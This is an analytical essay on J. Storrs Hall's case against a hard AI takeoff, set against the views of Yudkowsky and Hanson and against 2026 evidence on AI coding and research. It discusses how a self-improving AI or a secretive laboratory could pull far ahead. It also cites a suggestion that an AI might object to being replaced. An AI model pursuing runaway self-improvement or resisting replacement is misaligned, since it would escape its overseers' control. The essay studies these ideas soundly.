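# J. Storrs Hall's case against a hard takeoff in AI

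## Hall, the Singularity Institute and what they disagreed about

J. Storrs Hall is an American computer scientist who argued, in papers and essays between 2007 and 2009, that artificial intelligence would not suddenly outstrip the rest of the world. The people most committed to the opposite view worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small Californian non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their chief spokesman was the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both sides thought machines could improve themselves without limit, but they disagreed about how fast this would happen and whether one system could get far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks or even hours. Hall expected AIs to improve over years, at about the pace of the computer industry, while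 buying and selling in the ordinary economy.

How fast AIs improve and how far one AI gets ahead of the others are separate questions that are easily confused. Every AI in the world could improve sharply in the same month without any of them gaining a lead. Or one AI could gain 5% a year on its rivals, too slowly to be called an explosion, and reach about seven times their level after forty years. Hall's argument about trade is mostly about the lead, and his growth calculations are mostly about the speed.

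### Good's argument and the vocabulary of takeoff

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the idea behind the dispute in a few sentences, which *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008) reproduces in full. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

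Good's argument does not depend on how long each redesign takes. If each generation of machines needed twenty years to design the next, his reasoning would still hold, but the explosion would take centuries. The argument also holds only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on, the machines improve forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. Good also started from a machine already far above any human designer, which leaves open how a weaker machine would get that far.

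The Singularity Institute's answer to that last problem was the seed AI, an initial program designed to start recursive self-improvement, in which the AI improves the abilities it uses to make its next improvements. If this process takes the AI from roughly human level to far beyond human ability, the rise is called a hard takeoff when it happens within hours, days or weeks, and a soft takeoff when it happens over years or decades. Many writers called the whole upheaval "the Singularity", a word the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth.

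### The Singularity Institute's position

Yudkowsky argued at length for a hard takeoff in late 2008, in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In the collected debate, the question is whether generally intelligent AIs will be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". In his post "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky put the time scale at weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

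Yudkowsky (2008) described the mechanism in more detail in the companion post, *Hard Takeoff*, where he tentatively predicted a "discontinuity at the point where the AI understands how to do AI theory". An AI that can only rewrite its own source code can make its existing methods run better, but it presumably runs out of improvements to make. Better methods come from theory, which advances at human speed as long as humans supply it. Once the AI can also do the theory, it can use each advance to improve its own code and become better at theory, without waiting for humans.

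Yudkowsky also suspected that a midsize computer cluster, with the right design, could do high-grade thinking much faster than a human in serial terms (one step after another), even with less total computing power. This matters to his disagreement with Hall because, if he was right, a seed AI could get a good deal done before it needed to buy anything. A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* objected that Yudkowsky seemed to think of AI as mostly "written in the code". The more an AI's ability comes from what it has learned, the less it should gain from rewriting its code.

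### Hall's writings from 2006 to 2009

Hall worked on both AI and nanotechnology, and many of his readers knew him for his work on nanotechnology. He came up with Utility Fog, a hypothetical swarm of tiny robots that would link up to form whatever object the user wants. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs "Josh" Hall*, he also founded the newsgroup sci.nanotech and moderated it for a decade. He held a doctorate in computer science from Rutgers University, where he also did research, and was founding chief scientist of Nanorex. The Foresight Institute, a think tank founded in 1986 to educate the public about nanotechnology, announced Hall as its president on 11 February 2009 in *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009).

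Hall and the Singularity Institute belonged to the same community. Less than four months before the appointment, the Foresight Institute had partnered with the Singularity Institute and others to hold the Singularity Summit in San Jose on 25 October 2008.

Hall's first essay on the subject reads more like a warning than a reassurance. Hall (2006), in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, published that March, began with hardware. Estimates of the computing power that would match a human ran from 10 to 10,000 teraops, a teraop being a trillion operations a second. A company, Hall reasoned, would pay at least a million dollars for a good decision-maker, and a million dollars had bought one teraop in 2000 and would buy a thousand in 2010. On that curve it bought about 60 in 2006, which clears the lowest estimates and falls far short of the highest. Hall concluded that the hardware for a cleverly programmed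 AI was already affordable and that only the knowledge of how to program it was missing. (The curve doubles every year, which is faster than the 60% a year Hall used for Moore's Law, the growth of computing power per dollar, in his 2009 calculation.)

Hall argued in 2006 that the watershed would be "a program that learns and extends itself", and he thought it foolish to rule one out within ten years. He therefore considered runaway AI "quite possibly the first of the 'big' problems to hit", since it could arrive before full molecular manufacturing. He expected strong AI to appear first in corporate management, and next in the military, and worried that companies would program it to compete first and attend to ethics later, if ever. He also thought a learning system would modify itself and so have a good chance of getting around any rules its makers gave it. He proposed keeping such AIs under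 the supervision of institutions that answer to very large numbers of people, as democratic governments do.

By October 2006 Hall had submitted *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), a paper with a different tone. It began as a talk at AI@50, a conference marking fifty years of AI research, and became a chapter of his next book before he turned it into a paper. The journal *Minds and Machines* published it online in September 2007. Hall noted the concern of Vinge and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a self-improving AI could emerge too quickly for humans to guide it, but saw "several reasons for a lack of alarm". He argued that only the top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that one of them, working on nothing else, would roughly equal one normal person. Early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Unlimited self-improvement would take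 a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would come more slowly than people had imagined.

Between March and October 2006, Hall changed his view of what one machine could do. In March he treated a single program that could learn and extend itself as the turning point, but by October he thought one such program was not enough. It would be too strong to call this a reversal, because the earlier essay gave no speed for the runaway and so had not predicted a hard takeoff. His hardware figures also barely changed. He still thought that mature software might run a human equivalent on 10 to 100 teraops, and added that early versions would need more.

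In his 2007 book, *Beyond AI*, Hall wrote that the notion of a single AI taking off and dominating the world "by its own efforts is ludicrous". A review on the Bayesian Investor Blog called this claim the book's biggest disappointment. The reviewer, Peter (2007), granted that Hall probably had semi-plausible grounds for rejecting some of these scenarios, because the speeds that some people imagined were improbable. But Hall had noticed that large differences in ability among AIs could remove the pressure on them to cooperate, and then had dropped the point. Peter argued that if AIs improve at different rates for long enough, such differences will develop anyway and make most of the book's discussion of machine ethics irrelevant. The objection is a good one, because it leads to a dominant AI even if takeoff is slow, as Hall expected. To answer it, Hall needed to explain why the leading AIs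 would not keep extending their lead.

He offered one the following year, at the first Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-08). The workshop programme lists one talk by Hall, "Engineering Utopia", alongside "The Basic AI Drives" by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Hall later wrote that he had taken the third of his 2009 blog posts from a paper he gave at AGI-08. In that post he argues that an AI does better to trade for its improvements than to make them alone.

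### The Foresight posts

Hall opened the blog series on 10 February 2009, the day before Foresight announced his appointment. In the first post, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 1*, he used a principle from computing called Amdahl's Law. If only half of a program can run in parallel, extra processors can never make it more than twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. Hall thought economies behave the same way. A workshop with computer-controlled lathes gains little when the price of the computer halves every year if the lathe, the floor space and the power stay expensive.

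In his second post, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, Hall proposed measuring the takeoff by the growth of the world economy, because smarter minds or machines make a difference only by getting more done. Hanson had found two great jumps in the growth rate of human output, about 250-fold with agriculture and 60-fold with the Industrial Revolution, and guessed that another in that range would have the economy doubling every week to every month. (Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by those two factors actually gives three weeks to three months.) Hall called Hanson's estimate "a bit hard to swallow" and supposed instead that the jumps shrink by a factor of four each time, from 250 to 60 to 15. A 15-fold jump would reduce the doubling time to one year, close to the pace of Moore's Law.

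Hall chose the factor of four himself, so the match with Moore's Law is weak evidence, and he called the exercise a "shot in the dark". He forecast that economic growth would rise from roughly 5% a year to between 70% and 100% over about a decade, some time in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s. That is an enormous change by any historical standard, but it is much slower than what Hanson had in mind, even though Hanson was the sceptic in the debate with Yudkowsky.

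In the same post Hall objected to the word "singularity" itself. Exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate, never reaches infinity in finite time. Reaching it takes hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate keeps rising. Hall wrote that positive feedback loops produce exponential growth. Some do, but feedback that strengthens as the system grows can produce hyperbolic growth, at least until some resource runs short. Much of Hall's disagreement with Yudkowsky is about which kind of feedback self-improving AI would have.

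The third post, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (17 February), took on the hard takeoff directly. Hall described the worry, common in "some transhumanist and singularitarian schools of thought", that a seed AI might produce hyper-intelligent machines literally overnight. Besides the trade argument, he complained that many such stories were circular because they seemed to assume superhuman ability at the start. Good's machine has that ability by definition, but Yudkowsky's discontinuity requires only an AI that can do AI theory the way human researchers do, so the complaint does not obviously apply to his argument.

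In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, Hall guessed that researchers would find the "secret trick" of AI, how to get a mind to extend itself, within the next decade. Robots in the 2020s would then learn new tasks the way humans do, and by 2030 the AI sector would begin to put significant pressure on the economy. He called this a speculation, "albeit a fairly well informed one".

Hall and the Singularity Institute were far apart even on what superhuman intelligence would be. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, Hall held that a self-improving AI would resemble the scientific community but run faster. He imagined 100,000 high-end human equivalents, each running at 100 times human speed, wired together inside one robot's head. He was willing to call that a hyperhuman intellect, but he thought it would understand nothing that those humans could not have understood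 given enough centuries. He may be right, but such a robot would also do ten million researcher-years of work every year, and it would hardly help anyone competing with it that people could eventually follow its reasoning.

The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 6* is about diminishing returns. Hall estimated that his text editor from around 1980 had given him at least a tenth of the value of his current one, with perhaps a hundred-thousandth of the computing. He expected AI and nanotechnology to show the same pattern, with each extra unit of work going to a less valuable use than the last. He told readers to relax, since "the really weird stuff" should not arrive until after mid-century.

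### Yudkowsky's comment of 19 February 2009

Yudkowsky replied to Hall briefly in a comment under the third post, two days after it appeared. The comment went up as "Anonymous", so he added a second one to sign it. He wrote that he and Hanson "had this discussion at great length" on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. He linked to a summary of some of Hanson's views and referred readers to "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff" for a summary of some of his own. He also referred them to "Sustained Strong Recursion" for what he called a common sticking point, the difference between strongly recursive processes and others.

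The comment contained nothing else and addressed none of Hall's numbers or assumptions. Yudkowsky had written all three posts in 2008 to argue against Hanson, before Hall's post existed. Hall had not named Yudkowsky in the 2007 paper or the Foresight Institute post, and he signed no reply in the comments. Readers have to infer from posts on a related subject how Yudkowsky would have answered the trade argument.

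A fuller exchange could have followed within weeks. The organisers of *The Future of AI*, an AGI-09 workshop near Washington on 9 March 2009, announced a talk by Hanson on the economics of AI, a panel on the possibility of a hard takeoff, and a debate between Hall and Hugo de Garis called "Artilect War or Utopia?". De Garis was an AI researcher who expected a war over whether to build godlike machines. The workshop's list of recorded talks starts at two in the afternoon and includes none of these three events.

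## What an AI must be able to do before it can improve itself

Hall's 2007 paper starts from the long record of failed attempts to build a machine that keeps improving itself. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that programmers write a simple "child machine" and teach it the rest. Five years later the proposal for the Dartmouth conference, usually treated as the founding event of AI, listed self-improvement among the problems to study. For the next half-century researchers built programs that learned for a while and then stalled at a disappointingly low level. Many in the field concluded that no machine could go on learning and improving itself indefinitely, and they called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed that they were right about many programs but asked whether they were right about all possible ones.

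### Universality and the case against it

Hall used "universality" to mean a level of learning ability at which "a program can improve itself without limit". He borrowed the term from computing, where a universal machine can run any program if it has enough time and memory.

Universality may require more than human-level intelligence. If people built an AI exactly as clever as themselves, it could presumably build another at the same level, and so on forever, without any of them being better than the last. Speed doesn't make a mind universal either, because a faster computer can only do calculations that a slower one could eventually do.

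The first argument against universality is that animals such as crows, parrots and chimpanzees can learn, but each species has a clear limit on the concepts it can form. However long they work on it, "chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI". People may have a limit too. They learn fast in childhood and then settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world, and no individual's intelligence has ever grown exponentially.

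Programs had done no better. The ones that came closest were AM and Eurisko, both by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts by altering ones it already had, and Eurisko could also alter the rules of thumb that guided its search. Both seemed to work well at first and then stalled. Hall thought they hit a limit because, as concepts get more complex, a program has too many combinations to search. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a simpler example of the same pattern. A program that makes other programs run faster can also work on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it finds nothing more to improve.

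Hall's last argument against universality, a more theoretical one, is that any learner fast enough to be useful ought to be too narrow to be universal. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner has to favour some rules over others, a preference computer scientists call an inductive bias. A program that considers only evenly spaced sequences will immediately predict 8 after 2, 4, 6, but it will never learn another kind of sequence. A stronger bias lets a program learn faster but reduces the range of things it can learn.

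### The argument from the scientific community

Some of Hall's arguments for universality show only that nobody has ruled it out. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had described a method of prediction that finds any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations. Hall drew a parallel with biology, where living cells can build copies of themselves although no factory can. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, as AM did, and by that comparison it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall reasoned that some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to copy it.

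Hall also compared humans with their nearest relatives, chimpanzees, which number only about 100,000. Humans have almost the same genes but live everywhere on the planet. He thought only a general, unlimited learning ability could explain such a difference. But people learn most of what they know from other people, so humans could equally have succeeded because millions of limited minds pass on what they find.

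The argument Hall found most compelling is that a scientific community can overcome limits that stop a single scientist. A single scientist learns slowly, can hold only so much knowledge, and eventually ages and dies. Someone who has spent forty years with one theory may also be unable to see past it, and Hall suspected that the same would happen to a mind without limits on memory or lifespan. The community avoids getting stuck because its members have different biases. When Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift, most geologists had the wrong bias for the problem, but the field needed only a few people with the right one. Over time, the community searches through the possible biases and finds one that fits.

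A scientific community can learn things far outside what evolution prepared people for, such as Newtonian physics or the theory of computation, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it could learn in the long run. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and have them work together as scientists do. Hall concluded that a community of minds at roughly human level could achieve universality after all.

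Hall thought that the average person might fall just short of universality and that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. As evidence, he noted that about 1% of people become scientists or engineers, which roughly matches the share with IQs that high. This is poor evidence, because plenty of scientists score below the top 1% and plenty of people in the top 1% do something else. Hall knew this and assumed that the two groups cancel out. But even if the groups are the same size, a threshold of 140 is too high if people with lower IQs do good research.

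A larger gap in the argument is that Hall's slow takeoff requires a community of researchers to be necessary for open-ended learning, while the history of science shows only that one is sufficient. His evidence that a community is necessary is that human experts get set in their ways, which a machine might not do. Hall himself wondered whether a single sped-up AI with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself in an exponential takeoff, and he allowed that someone might find a more elegant mechanism than a community.

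Others define the threshold by what a single machine can do. The IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, published an essay on this question. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* says the one absolute requirement is an AI smart enough to understand its own design, and that any AI that deserves to be called general will meet it. Yampolskiy is less sure. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and he thinks a machine complex enough to improve itself might likewise have a design too complex for it to understand. Hall's community avoids this problem, since science can advance without any one scientist understanding all of it.

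### Why Hall expected a slow takeoff

Hall argued that takeoff would be slow because unlimited self-improvement has to wait until enough research-level AIs exist to form a community, which would take time. The few supercomputers able to run a human-level AI were already in use for other work. Even a complete theory of mind, which nobody had, would take years to turn into software, and the early versions would be full of bugs. Hall credited the human brain with the power of a thousand supercomputers, yet people still need years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field such as AI programming.

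The programmer and writer Tim Tyler went through these reasons one at a time in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*. He accepted that early systems would be slow and clumsy, but pointed out that enthusiasts would date the takeoff from a later moment. This is a good reply, because slow early development is weak evidence about how fast a mature system will improve. Tyler also quoted a remark from *Beyond AI* that the first AI computer scientist would just add one more scientist to the field. He answered that once such a scientist exists, its owners can copy it and have to train it only once. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, used the community as an argument for speed. She argued that if ordinary human effort is enough to create AI, a large population of sped-up AIs might run through many cycles of improvement quickly.

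Hall's figures give some idea of how long the wait for a community would be. He calculated from Moore's Law that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on a machine of the same price would work 1,000 times as fast as a person. It would finish a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. (He also said it would read an average book in one second, but one second at that speed equals only 17 minutes of human reading, so half a minute would be closer.) The factor of 1,000 assumes that speed doubles every year. At the 60% annual growth Hall used in 2009, speed would increase only about 110 times in ten years, and a 1,000-fold increase would take nearly fifteen.

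Suppose that unlimited self-improvement needs the work of 1,000 research scientists, and that one machine can run one research-level AI. An owner who starts with one machine and replaces it every year with a faster one at the same price reaches that output in ten years at Hall's 2007 rate. An owner who starts with 100 machines needs only a tenfold gain in speed, which takes a little over three years, and one who starts with 1,000 doesn't have to wait. The delay depends on how many copies the owner can afford to run when the software first works.

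If the world has only ten suitable machines, as Hall believed in 2007, the delay is six or seven years. But Hall also argued that the software was a long way off, and hardware gets cheaper every year until it arrives. His two reasons for expecting a slow takeoff therefore conflict. If the software arrives late enough, the community can form almost as soon as the first member exists.

However, copies of one AI may not form the kind of community Hall's argument requires. Scientists make progress together because they make different mistakes, but a thousand copies would all start with the same ones, and running them faster would only get them stuck sooner. Their owners would have to give them different training or experiences, which may not be hard but doesn't happen automatically. Real-world experiments also take time, however fast the experimenter thinks, a point Tyler credits to the AI developer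 Peter Voss, though researchers can run some kinds of experiment in simulation.

### The charge of circularity

In the third Foresight Institute post, Hall disputed a common assumption among people who expected an overnight takeoff, that an AI would be exceptionally good at improving software because it is made of software. He argued that the easy part of programming, making a given set of instructions run efficiently, was already mostly automatic, with tools that human programmers also had. The hard part is deciding what a program should do and how its pieces should fit together. A major improvement usually makes a program do something different that serves its purpose as well or better, and a programmer has to understand that purpose to recognize the improvement.

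Hall called the skill an AI needs to redesign itself "programming in the large" and thought it required the full range of human mental abilities. An AI's skill at it should therefore roughly match its general competence. An AI that could redesign itself overnight would already have to be far above human level, so it is circular to use such a redesign to explain how an AI got there.

In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy presents a general objection to self-improvement, that an AI needs more than human ability to start the process. He calls this "a kind of 'Catch 22'" and credits it to Hall's 2008 paper "Engineering Utopia". Hall's claim in the 2009 post was narrower. He criticized many of the common overnight scenarios, but still believed that human-level machines could improve themselves without limit if there were enough of them. Yampolskiy leaves open how much intelligence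 the process needs, guessing that human level might be enough. He also sketches a proof that no program can deliberately improve itself, because a program that can produce a more intelligent one must already be just as capable. But the same reasoning would imply that nobody could write a chess program that beats its author, which is false.

A commenter called JamesG gave a better reply on the day Hall published his post, objecting that Hall had assumed a computer with human-level computing power would be only as capable as a human. A person can hold about seven numbers in mind, while a computer can hold trillions and calculate with them accurately. Yampolskiy lists many more such advantages, including that an AI doesn't sleep, can absorb everything ever published, and can copy and edit itself.

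The comment points to something Hall missed, even though perfect arithmetic doesn't make a good designer and computers had been superb at arithmetic for sixty years without improving themselves. Machines don't acquire human abilities all at once. If programming in the large needs the full range of them, an AI can do it only when its weakest necessary ability reaches human level, and by then the others may be far above that level. Such an AI would start with the superhuman abilities that the overnight stories require, so they would no longer have to be assumed.

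### AI programmers in 2026

Hall's expectation that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers" was wrong about the programmers. Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's software before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure for September was over 90%, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which cites the company's filing with the US securities regulator. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Hall's point was about the order in which abilities would arrive, and programming came early, so the prediction was wrong even if these systems aren't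 yet human-level in every respect.

According to a footnote in the 2007 paper, a colleague told Hall that automatic programming had declined because a program can't understand a short description of what someone wants without knowing a great deal about the world. Hall took this as a sign that AI would learn to program late, which helps explain his mistake. Developers then built language models that learned about the world from enormous amounts of text, which made automatic programming easier, along with many other tasks.

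Hall's other test was programmers' output. He argued in 2009 that if automatic programming were easy for AI, programmers would already have assistants that drastically improved their performance. By 2026 they had such assistants, but it was harder to say how much their performance had improved as a result. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* warns that nobody knows how to convert the share of AI-written code into a gain in engineers' speed.

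The independent measurements are modest. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower in early 2025. In a second experiment, starting that August, ten of the same developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error included zero. METR thinks the true speedups are probably larger, because many developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason.

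*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Those who took up the new coding agents completed about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than they otherwise would have. They already had older AI tools, so the full effect of AI was probably larger. But more code also means more to check, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of the field, reports data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains had lasted, while review time and the number of bugs grew several times faster than those gains.

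Anthropic's figures are much higher. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and 金融界 reports a factor of more than 45 for the third quarter. Lines of code exaggerate the gain in productivity, as Anthropic says of its eightfold figure. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, and the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

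Even a fourfold gain cuts the time a piece of work takes by three-quarters, which is drastic by any ordinary standard. The independent studies ended before May 2026, so they don't cover later models. Hall's argument from the lack of AI assistants no longer works, at least inside the leading laboratories. But he was right that narrow techniques wouldn't produce such assistants, since the ones that arrived are general-purpose models.

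### AI researchers in 2026

Hall set the threshold for self-improvement at the ability of a research scientist, and AI now does parts of that job better than people do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without human help, for under $3 each on average. The graders at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the experts had made the mistakes. At that price, the calculations a thousand physicists could do in a day cost less than $3,000. For this kind of work, the scarcity of supercomputers that Hall described is no longer an obstacle to a community of AIs.

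In these problems, the method was known and somebody had already chosen the question. In mathematics, AI agents have gone further and solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize. Chandra and colleagues report no comparable breakthrough in physics. In their experience, agents are poor at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked to propose new problems, the agents dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers couldn't quantify these impressions and don't offer them as a forecast.

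Anthropic describes the same division in AI research. Each time it releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude is much weaker at choosing what to work on, though it is improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong choice and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% the following April.

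One of Anthropic's experiments comes close to Hall's artificial scientific community. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one, and let them share their findings. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Starting as copies of the same model evidently didn't stop them from making progress. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and those are the steps where a bias shared by all the copies would do the most harm. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

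Most of the reasons Hall gave in 2007 for a slow takeoff have failed. AI learned to program early, running an AI researcher can be cheap, and a copy of a trained model doesn't need another decade of education. He was right that the hardest part of the work is deciding what to build, but wrong that the rest couldn't be automated without it. His conclusion about speed has held up better than his reasons. Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from a few percent to over 90% in about nineteen months, and no overnight takeoff followed, because people still set the direction.

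Tyler expected the change to be gradual to the end. He doubted that progress would jump when humans finally left the process, since machines would already be writing most of the code. But Amdahl's Law, which Hall applied to economies in his first Foresight post, implies that the largest jump in speed could come when people hand over the last task. If choosing directions takes up a tenth of a research project and AI does everything else instantly, the project can go at most ten times as fast as before. Once AI takes over that last tenth, only other bottlenecks, such as the computing time that experiments need, limit the project's speed.

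## Why an AI would buy improvements instead of making them

Even an AI that could do every part of AI research might have better uses for its time. In the third post of his Foresight Institute series, Hall argued that a human-level AI would improve much faster by taking a job and buying better hardware with its pay than by working on itself. People make the same choice when they buy a faster computer instead of learning to design chips.

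### The make-or-buy calculation

Hall began by estimating how much one researcher adds to progress in AI. He assumed that 1% of Americans are scientists or engineers and that 1% of those work in fields related to cognitive science, which comes to 30,000 people. Assuming that together they improve AI at the Moore's Law rate, he put each person's contribution at 0.00002 a year. He didn't state the rate, but his figures imply 60% a year (30,000 × 0.00002 = 0.6).

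A human-level AI counts as one more researcher, so a year of full-time work on itself would make it 0.002% better. Hall thought few AIs could afford to work on themselves full-time. An AI has to pay for power, space and equipment like any other business, so it can spend no more than its profit on improvement. Hall guessed that profit at 10%, which would cut the gain to 0.0002% a year. He didn't give the 0.002% or 0.0002% figures himself, but called the growth "essentially flat".

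If the AI instead works as an accountant and replaces its hardware every year, it grows by about 60% a year, because the same money buys 60% more computing power each year. That is 30,000 times as fast as it would grow by doing research full-time. Buying is faster because every new chip draws on the work of the whole research community, and each customer pays only a tiny share of the cost.

Hall assumed that the accountant could afford new hardware every year. Suppose instead that the machine costs $1 million, and that the AI earns $60,000 a year and spends a tenth of that on hardware (these figures are not Hall's). It then grows by 0.6% in the first year rather than 60%, but 0.6% is still 300 times what full-time research would add.

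Hall called his conclusion "very robust" and said it would hold even if the AI reinvested everything and the field needed only 1% as many researchers. The arithmetic supports this. If 300 people produce the whole 60% annual improvement, each contributes 0.2%, so an AI that works only on itself still does 300 times worse than one that replaces its hardware every year. Even the accountant with the million-dollar machine does three times better. But Hall didn't vary the most important assumption, that one AI does the work of one researcher. An AI that could do the work of 30,000 researchers would match the market's rate of improvement on its own from the first day.

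### The moving break-even point

An AI that trades for its improvements could do more research as it grows. Hall accepted that it should stop trading once it could match Moore's Law on its own, which by his figures happens at 30,000 human equivalents. He gave no date, but at 60% growth a year, an AI that starts as one human equivalent reaches that size in about 17 years if growth compounds continuously (ln 30,000 ÷ 0.6), or 22 years if it compounds once a year.

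Growth after that would be more dramatic than Hall's post suggests. In his model, doubling an AI's size doubles the percentage rate at which it improves itself, so its growth is hyperbolic. For an AI working alone, the formula reaches infinity in 50,000 years if it starts at one human equivalent, but in 20 months if it starts at 30,000. No real machine would follow the formula that far, but if the market stayed the same, Hall's own assumptions would still produce a runaway AI, with a delay of a couple of decades.

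Hall answered that as an AI got better at building chips, Intel and the rest of the market would improve too. He expected companies to use AIs as researchers once they cost less than people of similar ability, and the number of minds doing such research to grow at the Moore's Law rate. By the time the lone AI reached 30,000 human equivalents, the research community would also have grown 30,000-fold, to 900 million.

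This argument works only if the AI and the community grow at the same rate, which Hall assumed rather than showed. If the AI doubled every year while the community grew by 60%, it would catch up in 46 years. Hall's AI also has a tiny share of the world's research capacity because he assumed its owner had only one copy. A company that could run 30,000 copies from the start would match Hall's entire field of human researchers.

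### Hanson and Yudkowsky on self-sufficiency

Hanson had made a more general case for trade in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", which he excerpted in his debate with Yudkowsky. He thought futurists imagined things far more self-sufficient than anything in a modern economy, such as space colonies that make everything they need. A self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier to build than one in space, yet hardly anyone wants one. People are rich because they depend on the work of others all over the world. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, but so do small groups that trade, and the traders stay far ahead, which is the same point Hall makes with numbers in his moving break-even point.

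Yudkowsky agreed with much of this about ordinary companies. Hanson had used Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, as an example of someone who might have taken over the world by using tools to make better tools. Yudkowsky replied that a firm that creates only 1% of the progress it uses can't pull far ahead, because becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. He wrote that a firm with no realistic hope of beating the world "may as well join it". But he made an exception for a tool that was itself a mind and could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work. He also thought a factory that could build things atom by atom would free its owner from most suppliers.

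### What the market may not sell

Hall's AI can easily buy hardware, but better software may be harder to get. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky argued that AIs with different designs would struggle to trade what they had learned. Even two AIs running the same code would in effect be thinking in different languages if they saw the same apple and formed their own concepts of it. He thought changes to source code would be just as hard to pass on, so he expected each AI's improvements to stay with that AI. An AI could buy a complete, better AI instead, but that would replace it rather than improve it, and the AI might object even if its owner were happy with the replacement.

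Sellers may also keep their best work to themselves. Hall compared an AI that makes all its own improvements with one that buys them, but left out an AI that buys what others sell and keeps its own discoveries secret. One AI among 30,000 researchers would gain almost nothing from secrecy. But suppose one laboratory does a fifth of the world's research and shares none of it. Using Hall's figure of 60% improvement a year, the laboratory improves by 60% and everyone else by 48%, so its lead doubles about every nine years. If it does half of the world's research, its lead doubles in a little over three years. This is the biggest weakness in Hall's argument, because a laboratory can pull ahead without giving up trade.

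Yudkowsky described an extreme case, a race to run copies of human minds on computers. A group could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that no partner was keeping secret a trick that made its own copies run ten times as fast. If the copies already think 10,000 times as fast as people, a fifty-minute lead gives them about an extra year to think.

### Whether an AI is an average researcher

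In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky challenged the figure of 0.00002 itself. He argued that scientists have greatly improved their knowledge and methods, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, then use the better ones to rewrite them again. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Spending the interest gives the owner a total of y = mt, which grows linearly, while using it to buy more bonds gives dy/dt = my, so y grows exponentially. He reasoned that if unchanging brains already produce exponential progress, progress should follow a different curve once the results also improve the brains.

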